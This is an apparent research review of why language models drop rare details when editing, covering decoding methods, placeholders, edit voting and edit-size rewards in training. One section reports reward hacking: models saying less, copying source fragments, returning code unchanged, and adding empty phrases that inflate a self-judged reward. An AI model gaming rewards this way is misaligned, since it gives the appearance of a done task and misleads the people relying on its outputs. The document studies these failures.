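Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for every token it writes. Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, reproduced the method on eight models and measured an increase from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds per token. The total number of tokens processed can rise by much less, because the second pass doesn't have to read the source. In the *Accept or Repair* experiments, the total rose by 18%, but the answers were only a few words long. An edited document is often about as long as its source, so the computation needed for editing would be closer to double.

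A fixed bonus avoids the second pass through the model that context-aware decoding requires. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* makes this advantage hard to see because it estimates the overhead of context-aware decoding at about 0.001% of a normal step, a figure that can't include the second pass.

A larger obstacle for most users is that all these methods change the model's token scores while it is writing, which commercial services often don't allow. Anyone running an open model can use them, but customers of a closed model mostly depend on its developer to do so.

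The weight α also needs tuning. Xu found that raising it made summaries more factually consistent on two question-focused datasets but reduced their word overlap with human-written ones. On medical questions, setting α to 0.5 raised the FactKB consistency score from 89.1 to 93.3 and lowered the ROUGE-L overlap score from 24.0 to 23.1. The human summaries reworded their sources heavily, so less overlap with them does not necessarily mean a worse summary.

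Errors in the source pose a different problem. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out that earlier contrastive methods all favour the context over the model's own knowledge. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B contexts containing false facts in 267 cases where it could answer correctly without help. It answered wrongly in 19.9% of cases with ordinary decoding, 47.9% with context-aware decoding and 69.7% with AdaCAD. It answered correctly in 11 to 13% of cases with all three methods, so the extra wrong answers mostly came from cases where it had previously declined to answer.

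AdaCAD can't avoid this, because the divergence shows that the source and the model disagree but not which is right. When the facts were false, its average weight was 0.375 if the model knew the answer and 0.367 if it didn't. But when the facts were true, AdaCAD did better than every other method tested.

When users ask for polishing or translation, they usually want the model to follow the source even where it is mistaken. But correcting scanned text requires departing from the source. Context-aware decoding would protect "vándulos", the recognition error for "vándalos" in the Spanish archive, just as it protects "trehalose", because the word is improbable without the source. Pham and Tran argue that resolving such conflicts requires an estimate of how often the source is right. An editor needs the same estimate to decide whether a rare word is a slip.

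### Why changing the temperature doesn't restore source words

Temperature changes how far apart the probabilities are but never their order. If "sucrose" has 55% and "trehalose" 45%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces "trehalose" to 40%, and raising it to 2 increases "trehalose" to 47.5%. The calculation uses only the probabilities with the source in view, so "trehalose" gets no advantage from the source having made it 450 times as likely.

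A higher temperature also makes the model more likely to miscopy words it would otherwise get right. Suppose a model copies 2,000 tokens, each time assigning 99.9% probability to the correct token and 0.1% to a wrong one. We would expect two wrong tokens at temperature 1, 0.002 at 0.5, and about 20 at 1.5. A setting that occasionally preserves "trehalose" could damage many other details.

Both theory and experiments show that raising the temperature is risky. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a higher temperature makes a model more likely to copy a string of bits incorrectly. In *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026), Llama 2 7B translated English into Chinese and produced 0.95 characters per source character at temperature 0.1, but 45.6 at temperature 1.5, because the output had collapsed. Models newer than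 Llama 2 may tolerate higher temperatures.

Two results weaken the claim that greedy decoding causes the loss of rare detail. In *EVALOOOP* (2025), 13 models rewrote programs repeatedly until the programs stopped working, which took an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. Wang and colleagues found that greedy decoding gave better news summaries than top-p sampling.

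The best evidence comes from the test on contradictory passages. Llama 3 70B used greedy decoding throughout, yet its accuracy rose by 28 points when context-aware decoding changed the probabilities. For those answers, the problem was how the model ranked the candidates, not the rule of choosing the highest-ranked one, although that rule does mean that a bad ranking always leads to a bad choice.

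Some texts need both variety and exactness. *Control the Temperature* (2025) measures how much accuracy a model would lose by sampling at each position, and argues for greedy decoding where the risk is high. In an edited protocol, the model would choose the dose greedily even if it sampled the wording around it.

### Placeholders and enforced terms

A program can also hide a detail from the model and put it back afterwards. Before asking for a polish, it could turn the protocol line into:

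`Hold at TEMP1 for TIME1 in SUGAR1.`

Here `SUGAR1` stands for "0.3 M trehalose, not sucrose". The model might return "Incubate the sample at `TEMP1` for `TIME1` in `SUGAR1`", and the program would then restore the original details. The model never has to write "trehalose", so the low probability it assigns to that word can't affect the result.

The model can still drop or misplace a placeholder. A program can check that each one appears exactly once and rerun the model if any don't. But the check would still pass if the model swapped `TIME1` and `TIME2`, giving two steps each other's durations. The model could also write "below `TEMP1`", which keeps the number but changes the instruction.

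Someone has to decide which words to protect. Simple rules can find numbers, units and chemical names from a list, but they are less likely to find a hedge such as "in most samples" or an unusual adjective such as "stained". Hiding a word from the model also hides its meaning, which the model may need to edit the rest of the sentence well.

Machine translation uses similar techniques for terminology. According to *Attention2Probability* (2025), one method replaces source terms with placeholders and inserts the approved translations at the end, while another writes the approved translation directly into the source sentence. A third uses beam search, which develops several partial translations at once, and favours the ones that contain the required terms.

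Forcing a model to use specific terms has drawbacks. *GLOSS-MT* (2026) notes that constrained beam search can guarantee a term but is slow and handles grammatical endings poorly. For example, a glossary might supply "président" where the sentence needs "présidente". *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) adds that enforcing terms during translation can lower quality, because the method applies them even when they make the sentence wrong.

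In *It Takes Two*, Jaswal (2025) combined a translation system trained on terminology with a language model that revised its output. Letting the language model fit the terms to the context produced better translations than enforcing them strictly. This gives the model some choice over the terms, so a program should still check that each one appears in an acceptable form. *IFMTBench* (2026), a benchmark of translation instructions, includes similar requirements, such as using glossary terms, keeping placeholders exactly and leaving code untranslated.

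### Returning only the changes

In polishing, correction and repair, the model doesn't need to rewrite text that should stay the same. It can return a list of replacements, which a program applies to the original. For the sentence "We are storing the enzyme since 2019 in trehalose for to keep it active", two would be enough:

- replace "are storing" with "have been storing"
- replace "for to keep" with "to keep"

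The program copies everything else, so "2019" and "trehalose" can't change. Copying protects the text more reliably than prompting the model to preserve it, because it doesn't depend on how well the model follows the request.

Grammar-correction networks used this idea before chatbots did. Some had a copy mechanism, which let them take a word directly from the source instead of generating it from their vocabulary. Others, like GECToR, labelled each source word with an operation such as keep, delete or replace.

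Such systems need special training, but they remain competitive on text with few errors. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* tested a version of GECToR with 0.4 billion parameters, which had a precision of 56.1% on website text. The prompted language models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, reached at most 42.0%, even with the paper's method for removing unnecessary edits. However, GECToR found only 28.3% of the annotators' corrections, fewer than the language models did.

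Coding agents already use replacements, and many have to quote the old code exactly before replacing it. The edit fails if the quotation doesn't match the file, or if it matches in several places. These failures waste time, but they can also catch mistakes. If the model misremembers a 37-second delay as 30 seconds while quoting the code, the program rejects the edit instead of silently changing the delay.

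*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents replace, insert or remove a named part of a program, such as a function, without quoting the existing code exactly. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the pass rate by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points for most of the six models tested, and most of them also used 12 to 38% fewer tokens. GPT-5-nano gained 20.8 points, largely because the share of its attempts that produced no patch fell from 46.6% to 7.2%.

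The study didn't measure how much unrelated code the agents changed. Replacing a whole function also protects only the code outside it. In the payment example, an agent that replaces the function `pay` has to write the 37-second delay again and could change it. If it replaces only `range(attempts - 1)`, the delay stays unchanged. Smaller replacements protect more of the code, but they require more precise instructions about where each change belongs.

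A model with the right tools can still rewrite the whole file, as many did in the DELEGATE-52 test of repeated edits. To guarantee that this doesn't happen, the software has to refuse full rewrites. It could also reject any replacement that changes a protected number or exceeds a length limit. Neither measure helps much with translation or summarising, where the model has to write nearly everything anew.

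A less strict version penalises departures from the draft without forbidding them. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) tested this for models that revise machine translations. At each step, the program lowers the score of words that don't appear in the nearby part of the draft. The penalty added less than 5% to the running time of Gemma 3 1B. Like context-aware decoding, it requires access to the model's scores.

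### Voting on edits

Comparing several of a model's attempts can remove an unnecessary change that appears in only some of them. The edit-voting method mentioned earlier samples eight corrections of the same sentence, then applies to the original only the edits that appear in at least a chosen number of samples.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B corrected "the semester start" to "the semester starts", but also changed "can not" to "can't" and the British spelling "travelling" to the American "traveling". All three edits remained with a threshold of four votes, but only the grammatical correction remained when the threshold was seven.

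The researchers chose the threshold for each dataset using separate development texts. On website text with few errors, the best threshold for the three prompted models was a unanimous vote. The table shows the results for greedy decoding and for a unanimous vote, as percentages.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 → 40.8 | 63.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 → 37.9 | 61.5 → 33.1 |
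| Qwen3-8B | 36.0 → 42.0 | 53.5 → 46.8 |

Voting made the edits more precise but lost some valid corrections, including nearly half of them for Llama. Part of the gain came from removing irrelevant text that the models had added after the corrected sentence, which is a different problem from over-editing. Voting worked less well on texts that needed many changes. For German learners' writing, it lowered the overall score of all three models tested.

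Voting needs only the model's output, so it also works with closed models. It requires eight generations instead of one, although most of the benefit came from the first four to eight samples.

Voting removes most errors that a model makes occasionally, but not those it makes almost every time. Suppose a change is accepted only if it appears in at least seven of eight attempts. If a model changes "11 minutes" to "10 minutes" in 30% of its attempts, the error will pass the vote about once in 800 sentences. If it does so in 95% of its attempts, the error will pass 94% of the time.

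Voting can sometimes keep a detail even when every attempt drops it. If three of eight attempts replace "trehalose" with "sucrose", three with "sugar" and two with "glucose", no replacement has enough votes, and the original word stays. But if all eight write "sucrose", the detail is lost. Voting is therefore least able to fix errors caused by a strong preference for one typical word.

The results on website text suggest that such repeated edits are common. Even among edits that appeared in all eight samples, about 60% did not match the annotators' corrections. Some of these were probably harmless or valid alternatives, but agreement between samples clearly doesn't prove that an edit is needed. *Confident but Wrong* found a similar problem within single outputs. Relaxing its penalty wherever the model was confident worked worse than applying it everywhere, apparently because the model was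 as confident about unnecessary edits as about useful ones.

When a detail must not change, protecting its span is safer than voting, because protection doesn't depend on the model's confidence or consistency. Voting is more useful for the many ordinary words that nobody thought to protect.

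## How can a model be trained to keep unusual content?

Decoding methods and edit formats work around a model's tendencies. Training can change those tendencies if the examples or the reward distinguish an editor that keeps a detail from one that loses it. The best-tested training methods have slightly different aims. They train models to make small code repairs, give answers that follow a passage, or correct grammar without changing good sentences. None of them specifically rewards keeping rare details, but they give some idea of which training carries over to new material and how it can go wrong.

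### Four ways to train for smaller repairs

Zhu and colleagues, who measured over-editing in code repair, also trained a model to do less of it. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and 4,141 programs with one to ten planted bugs each. They compared four methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning:** The model learns to reproduce the known smallest repair.
- **Fine-tuning on its own best attempts:** The model writes eight repairs for each program, then learns from the three smallest that pass the tests.
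- **Direct preference optimisation:** The model also writes eight repairs, but learns to prefer the smallest working one to the largest.
- **Reinforcement learning:** The model writes 16 repairs for each program, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward depends on the excess edit distance, which is how much more of the program the model changed than the known repair did:

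reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance, if the repair passes the tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails

A working repair with an excess of 0.05 earns 0.05. One with an excess of 0.35 earns −0.25, which is less than a repair that doesn't work. This penalty is harsh, since most users would rather have a bulky repair than a broken program, but it makes more sense here because every planted bug has a small repair.

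The researchers tested each method on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds, such as `min` in place of `max`. The last column shows the score on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Method | Correct, familiar bugs | Correct, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
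| Own best attempts | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning did best by far on familiar bugs but failed on more than half of the programs with new bugs. It seems to have taught the model to undo particular kinds of damage. The model's score for excess editing looks perfect only because the average leaves out failed repairs. Reinforcement learning kept edits small on new bugs without any loss of general coding skill.

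A second experiment, with one bug per program, includes an untrained model for comparison, which that table lacks. Reinforcement learning cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024 and barely changed the success rate (74.5% before and 75.3% after). Direct preference optimisation cut the excess further, to 0.013, but the success rate fell to 64.0%.

Training a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model, worked about as well as retraining the whole model, with 79.7% correct and an excess of 0.051. Zhu and colleagues conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference rather than a new skill, which fits their finding that adding one clause to the prompt also reduces excess edits.

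The preference also carried over to real bugs in Java, which was not in the training set. The excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.105 to 0.074 for a 14-billion-parameter model. But with or without the training, the smaller model fixed only about 7% of these bugs and the larger one about 15%, so this is weaker evidence than the Python results.

### When the reward counts only the tests

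A reward for passing tests may not be enough to protect unusual code. Although it doesn't depend on anyone's taste, it can make over-editing worse. When Zhu and colleagues left edit size out of the reward, excess editing on new bugs was 0.189, compared with 0.050 when they included it.

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B insert bugs into correct programs, then trained it to fix those bugs. The programs were in Python and Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed the tests, and the percentage that passed with an edit no larger than the reference repair ("precise").

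| Reward | Verilog, passed | Verilog, precise | Python, passed | Python, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.4 | 36.7 | 86.3 | 60.7 |
| Tests only | 68.4 | 8.5 | 89.8 | 47.4 |
| Tests and edit size | 68.7 | 68.1 | 91.2 | 81.6 |

When rewarded only for passing tests, the model fixed more Verilog programs but rewrote far more of each one. Adding edit size to the reward kept the higher success rate and made nearly all of the successful repairs precise. The benefit was much smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, whose precise Verilog repairs rose only from 34.1% to 37.4%.

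One of their examples closely resembles the loss of rare detail. A function had to round a number supplied as text, with halves rounded away from zero. The original code removed trailing zeros, treated positive and negative halves separately, and returned 0 for an empty string. Its only bug was that it swapped rounding up and rounding down for halves. The model trained on tests alone replaced the code with a short, standard-looking version that rounded −14.5 to −14 and did not handle an empty string. The model trained on both tests and edit size changed two lines.

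### How heavily should a large edit count?

In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) trained a model for a harder job, applying changes from real software projects written in Rust. They first had several models write the same functions, then had each model edit all the versions. Four open models made smaller changes to their own code than to other models' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, 7 of them statistically significant. A model's own code is roughly the code to which it assigns high probability, so this suggests that models change improbable code more, though the study did not measure probability.

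They then trained Olmo 3 7B, the heaviest editor of the group, with a reward that multiplies two scores:

reward = similarity × test score

similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × model's edit size ÷ developer's edit size)

Edit size is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). The test score gives 0.2 for code that builds, up to 0.4 for tests that the function already passed, and up to 0.4 for tests of the new behaviour.

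The three studies assign very different rewards to the same outcomes. In the table, a "large edit" is an excess of 0.35 for Zhu and colleagues, an above-average edit for Ke and colleagues, and an edit ten times the size of the developer's for Zhong and colleagues.

| Outcome | Zhu and colleagues | Ke and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, small edit | 0.10 | 0.975 to 1 | 0.75 |
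| Works, large edit | −0.25 | 0.95 to 0.975 | 0.23 |
| Code returned unchanged | −0.20 | 0 | up to about 0.60 |

Ke and colleagues' penalty for edit size is at most 0.05 in their main Python run, so a working repair always scores higher than a broken one. Such a small penalty can still work because the training compares attempts at the same program, and once nearly all of them pass, their scores differ mainly because of edit size.

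They also switched the penalty on for a program only once at least 80% of the attempts passed. This delay seems to matter little, because penalising large edits from the start gave almost the same share of precise repairs (81.7% instead of 81.6%). Making the penalty five times as strong lowered that share to 77.9%.

The last row of the table shows a problem with the *CROCODIL* reward. An unchanged function that still builds can score about 0.6, because it passes every test it passed before and its similarity is nearly 1. A perfect edit twice the size of the developer's also scores 0.6. The trained model returned about 20% of functions unchanged, and it often failed to apply a requested renaming throughout the code.

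Those unchanged functions account for part of the overall drop in edit size. Edit size is scaled so that 0 is the smallest edit any of the compared editors made and 1 is the largest. On functions by Qwen3.5, the average fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On tasks that the model solved both before and after training, it fell from 0.31 to 0.22, a smaller but still clear improvement. The share of edits that passed every test rose slightly, from 16.9% to 19.1%.

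None of these rewards takes into account which code changed. In the earlier payment example, Zhu and colleagues' reward would be −0.02 for the edit that replaces the 37-second delay and −0.09 for the one that keeps the delay but adds a harmless logging line. The smallest repair still gets the highest reward, 0.10, so training should favour keeping the delay.

### Passages that contradict what the model knows

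A penalty on edit size is of little use in summarising or translation, where the reward has to check whether the output agrees with the source.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called CANOE. The researchers took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write a short passage and a question about each. For half of the 10,000 training questions, they replaced the answer with a similar but wrong one, so that the passage contradicted the real fact.

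If a passage says that Super Mario comes from Japan and the question asks for the country, a model can earn the reward from memory without reading the passage. If the passage says France instead, only a model that follows the passage earns the reward. A model that always answered from memory would get at most half of the 10,000 questions right. Matched pairs work on the same principle.

For each question, the model writes a long answer and then a short one, and can earn three points:

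1. one if the short answer matches the passage's answer exactly
2. one if the model can find the right short answer when it sees its own long answer in place of the passage
3. one if the output has the required format

The second point is an indirect check on longer text, which a program can't easily grade. The check rewards a long answer only for including the one fact the question asks about, so the answer could omit the rest of the passage without penalty.

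Training with CANOE raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on one set of contradictory passages from 58.2% to 80.9%. On tasks that were not in the training, the share of news summaries with no unsupported statement rose from 64.2% to 74.4%, and the share of simplified texts with none rose from 77.1% to 84.4%. GPT-4o still did better on both of those tasks, at 80.7% and 88.1%. The models are old. Checking for unsupported statements also doesn't penalise omissions, so the results don't show that the summaries kept more detail.

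How much did the contradictions contribute? Si and colleagues retrained the model with ordinary passages in place of the contradictory ones.

| Average score | Untrained | Trained without contradictions | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, accuracy | 51.9 | 67.8 | 73.1 |
| Longer texts, no unsupported statement | 66.6 | 69.7 | 74.6 |

The contradictions accounted for about a quarter of the gain on short answers and three-fifths of the gain on longer texts. Replacing just 1,000 questions that mixed several passages also lowered the longer-text score, by almost as much, to 70.2.

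A second study also suggests that contradictions help but aren't essential. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 ordinary reading questions. Its accuracy on a test with contradictory passages rose from 28.2% to 61.8% when the reward was for exact answers, and to 70.4% when the model also judged whether the passage supported each answer "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". Some of the first gain may come from the base model learning to answer in the right format. With the added judgement, average accuracy on the ordinary questions fell from 62.1% to 57.0%.

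This training doesn't quite match the problem of rare detail. Si and colleagues used facts about the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages, where the passage contradicts something the model has learned. A model hasn't learned how long one laboratory incubated its samples. It only assigns "10 minutes" a higher probability than "11 minutes". Training a model to follow a passage over a learned fact may well help it keep a source's detail when a different one is more probable, but neither study tested that.

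### Teaching a model to leave correct sentences alone

For grammar correction, the simplest method is to change the training data. Developers of older correction systems often removed sentences without errors, because those systems corrected too little. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* argues that language models correct too much and need more error-free sentences. The paper turns each training example into two, so the model learns to change "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat" and to return "Alice has a cat" unchanged.

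The table shows the effect on Gemma 2 9B, tested on learners' writing.

| Training data | Sentences with errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 100% | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| Original mix | about two-thirds | 69.0% | 57.1% |
| Corrected versions added | about two-fifths | 71.4% | 53.4% |

We would expect this if the model learns from the data how common mistakes are, because it then becomes more cautious about correcting anything, including real errors.

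In a second technique, the researchers trained the model on sentences with errors first, then only on correct sentences, and used the learning rate (how far each example moves the model) to control its caution. At a learning rate of 0.0000001, precision was 65.9% and recall was 58.2%. At 0.0000003, they were 73.6% and 48.7%. At 0.0000005, precision rose to 79.7% but recall fell to 24.8%, so the model missed three-quarters of the annotators' corrections. The best learning rate depends on the model and the data, and small changes to it have large effects.

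The split examples are already close to matched pairs, because the two sources differ in one place and the model should treat them differently. But in each example, one source has a wrong word where the other has the right one. A model could learn to tell these apart perfectly and still treat a correct but unusual word as a mistake, because the examples don't teach it that unusual words are often right.

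### Earning the reward without doing the job

Some of the worst results came from models that learned shortcuts to a high reward. When Si and colleagues rewarded only correct short answers, the model began copying fragments of the source even when the task required a summary or a full explanation. GPT-4o's rating of the model's longer texts fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5, whereas the full method raised it to 79.7. Copied fragments agree with the source by definition, so the researchers could not use their faithfulness measure on this model.

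Another shortcut is to avoid mistakes by saying less. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe photographs without mentioning objects that weren't there. Their score combines accuracy and coverage:

score = harmonic mean of (1 − hallucination rate) and the share of real objects mentioned

The untrained model scored 64.2. Training it with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, lowered the score to 51.4, and training it instead with a variant called DAPO lowered the score to 33.3. Both methods gave each description a single reward, so one wrong object counted against every correct statement in that description.

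The researchers' own method instead rewarded each part of a sentence separately. It penalized any part that had a wrong object or no checkable object. In the remaining parts, it rewarded each new correct object and gave a smaller reward for repeated ones. The score rose to 78.7.

The labels also mattered, because a model gets no reward for mentioning a real object that the photographs' original labels leave out. For all three methods, the researchers therefore used a longer list of 160 kinds of object. AI models marked each kind as present or absent in 5,000 photographs, with manual checks. When the researchers trained their own method on the original labels instead, the model mentioned more of the objects on that shorter list (78.8%, up from 64.3%), but its coverage of the longer list hardly improved (52.0%, up from 50.5%). Training on the longer list raised that coverage to 69.6%. The model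 had learned to mention what it was rewarded for mentioning so, by analogy, an editor rewarded for keeping numbers may still drop hedges.

If another model decides the reward, the editor can also learn to earn higher rewards without editing better. Rentschler and Roberts saw the same problem when they trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward based only on its own judgement of whether each answer was correct. Accuracy passed 90%, then collapsed during longer training while the reward kept rising. The model had started adding empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four judges did not prevent the collapse, but giving the judge the true answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented it.

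### Training on matched pairs

A more direct method would be to train the model on matched pairs and reward it for keeping the planted details. None of the studies above tested this, so the design below is only a proposal.

Each training source would contain a detail to keep and an error to correct:

- "Incubate for 10 minutes, then transfers the tube to ice."
- "Incubate for 11 minutes, then transfers the tube to ice."

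The model has to correct the grammar of each line in a separate session. A program adds 1 point if the duration is correct and subtracts 1 if it is wrong or missing. It also adds 1 point if the model changes "transfers" to "transfer" and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. The table shows the scores a model would get with different editing habits.

| What the editor does | 10-minute source | 11-minute source | Total |
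|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the duration and corrects the verb | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Always writes 10 and corrects the verb | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always writes 11 and corrects the verb | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Copies the line unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes the line | −2 | −2 | −4 |

An editor that always writes 10 scores as well as a careful one on the first source, so training on ordinary text alone can't teach a model the difference. Training only on unusual details would also reward an editor that prefers odd values. Copying the text scores poorly because it keeps the planted error, and deleting it scores even lower because it loses the points for the duration.

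Planted errors need to be chosen as carefully as the rare details. Some should look unusual, such as "prios" for "priors", because if every improbable word in the training set were correct, the model would learn to leave typos alone. Others should look ordinary, such as "10 minutes" for a step that the protocol's summary table lists as 11. The source has to contain enough evidence for a careful reader to spot each error, or the reward would encourage guessing.

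The same pairs would work for direct preference optimisation. For the 10-minute source, the preferred edit has 10 and the rejected one has 11, and for the 11-minute source the labels are reversed. Each sentence is preferred once and rejected once, so the model gets no benefit from always preferring the familiar wording. Human raters with a typicality bias can't provide that balance. However, Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning may generalise better to new kinds of detail.

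Reinforcement learning can teach a model to keep a detail only if the model sometimes keeps it and sometimes loses it. If all 16 attempts at a source keep the detail, or all lose it, their rewards for it are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Suppose a model keeps each unusual detail in 84% of its attempts. The chance that all 16 attempts keep it is 0.84¹⁶, or about 6%, so nearly every source would be useful. If the model already keeps the detail 99% of the time, the chance is about 85%, and most of the computing would be wasted. The same problem would arise with a detail that the model almost never keeps. A short trial run could find sources with details that the model keeps only some of the time.

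A program should make the swaps, because a model may make other edits too. In the grammar study, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to fix only the spacing in three sets of corrected sentences, but it also changed the wording in 6 to 8% of the sentences. Most of these changes corrected errors that the annotators had missed, but about a tenth were wrong. Even a few such changes to a set of planted rare details could remove what the training is meant to protect.

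To check that the training works, researchers would have to test the model on kinds of detail it had not practised on. They could train it on durations, temperatures and concentrations, then test it on names, hedges and negations. Comparing it with a second copy, trained on the same number of edits with only a penalty for edit size, would show whether the pairs add anything. The trained model should have a smaller gap between typical and unusual details and still correct as many planted errors as before. If the gap closed only for numbers, the model would have learned to protect numbers, which a simple program can already do with placeholders.
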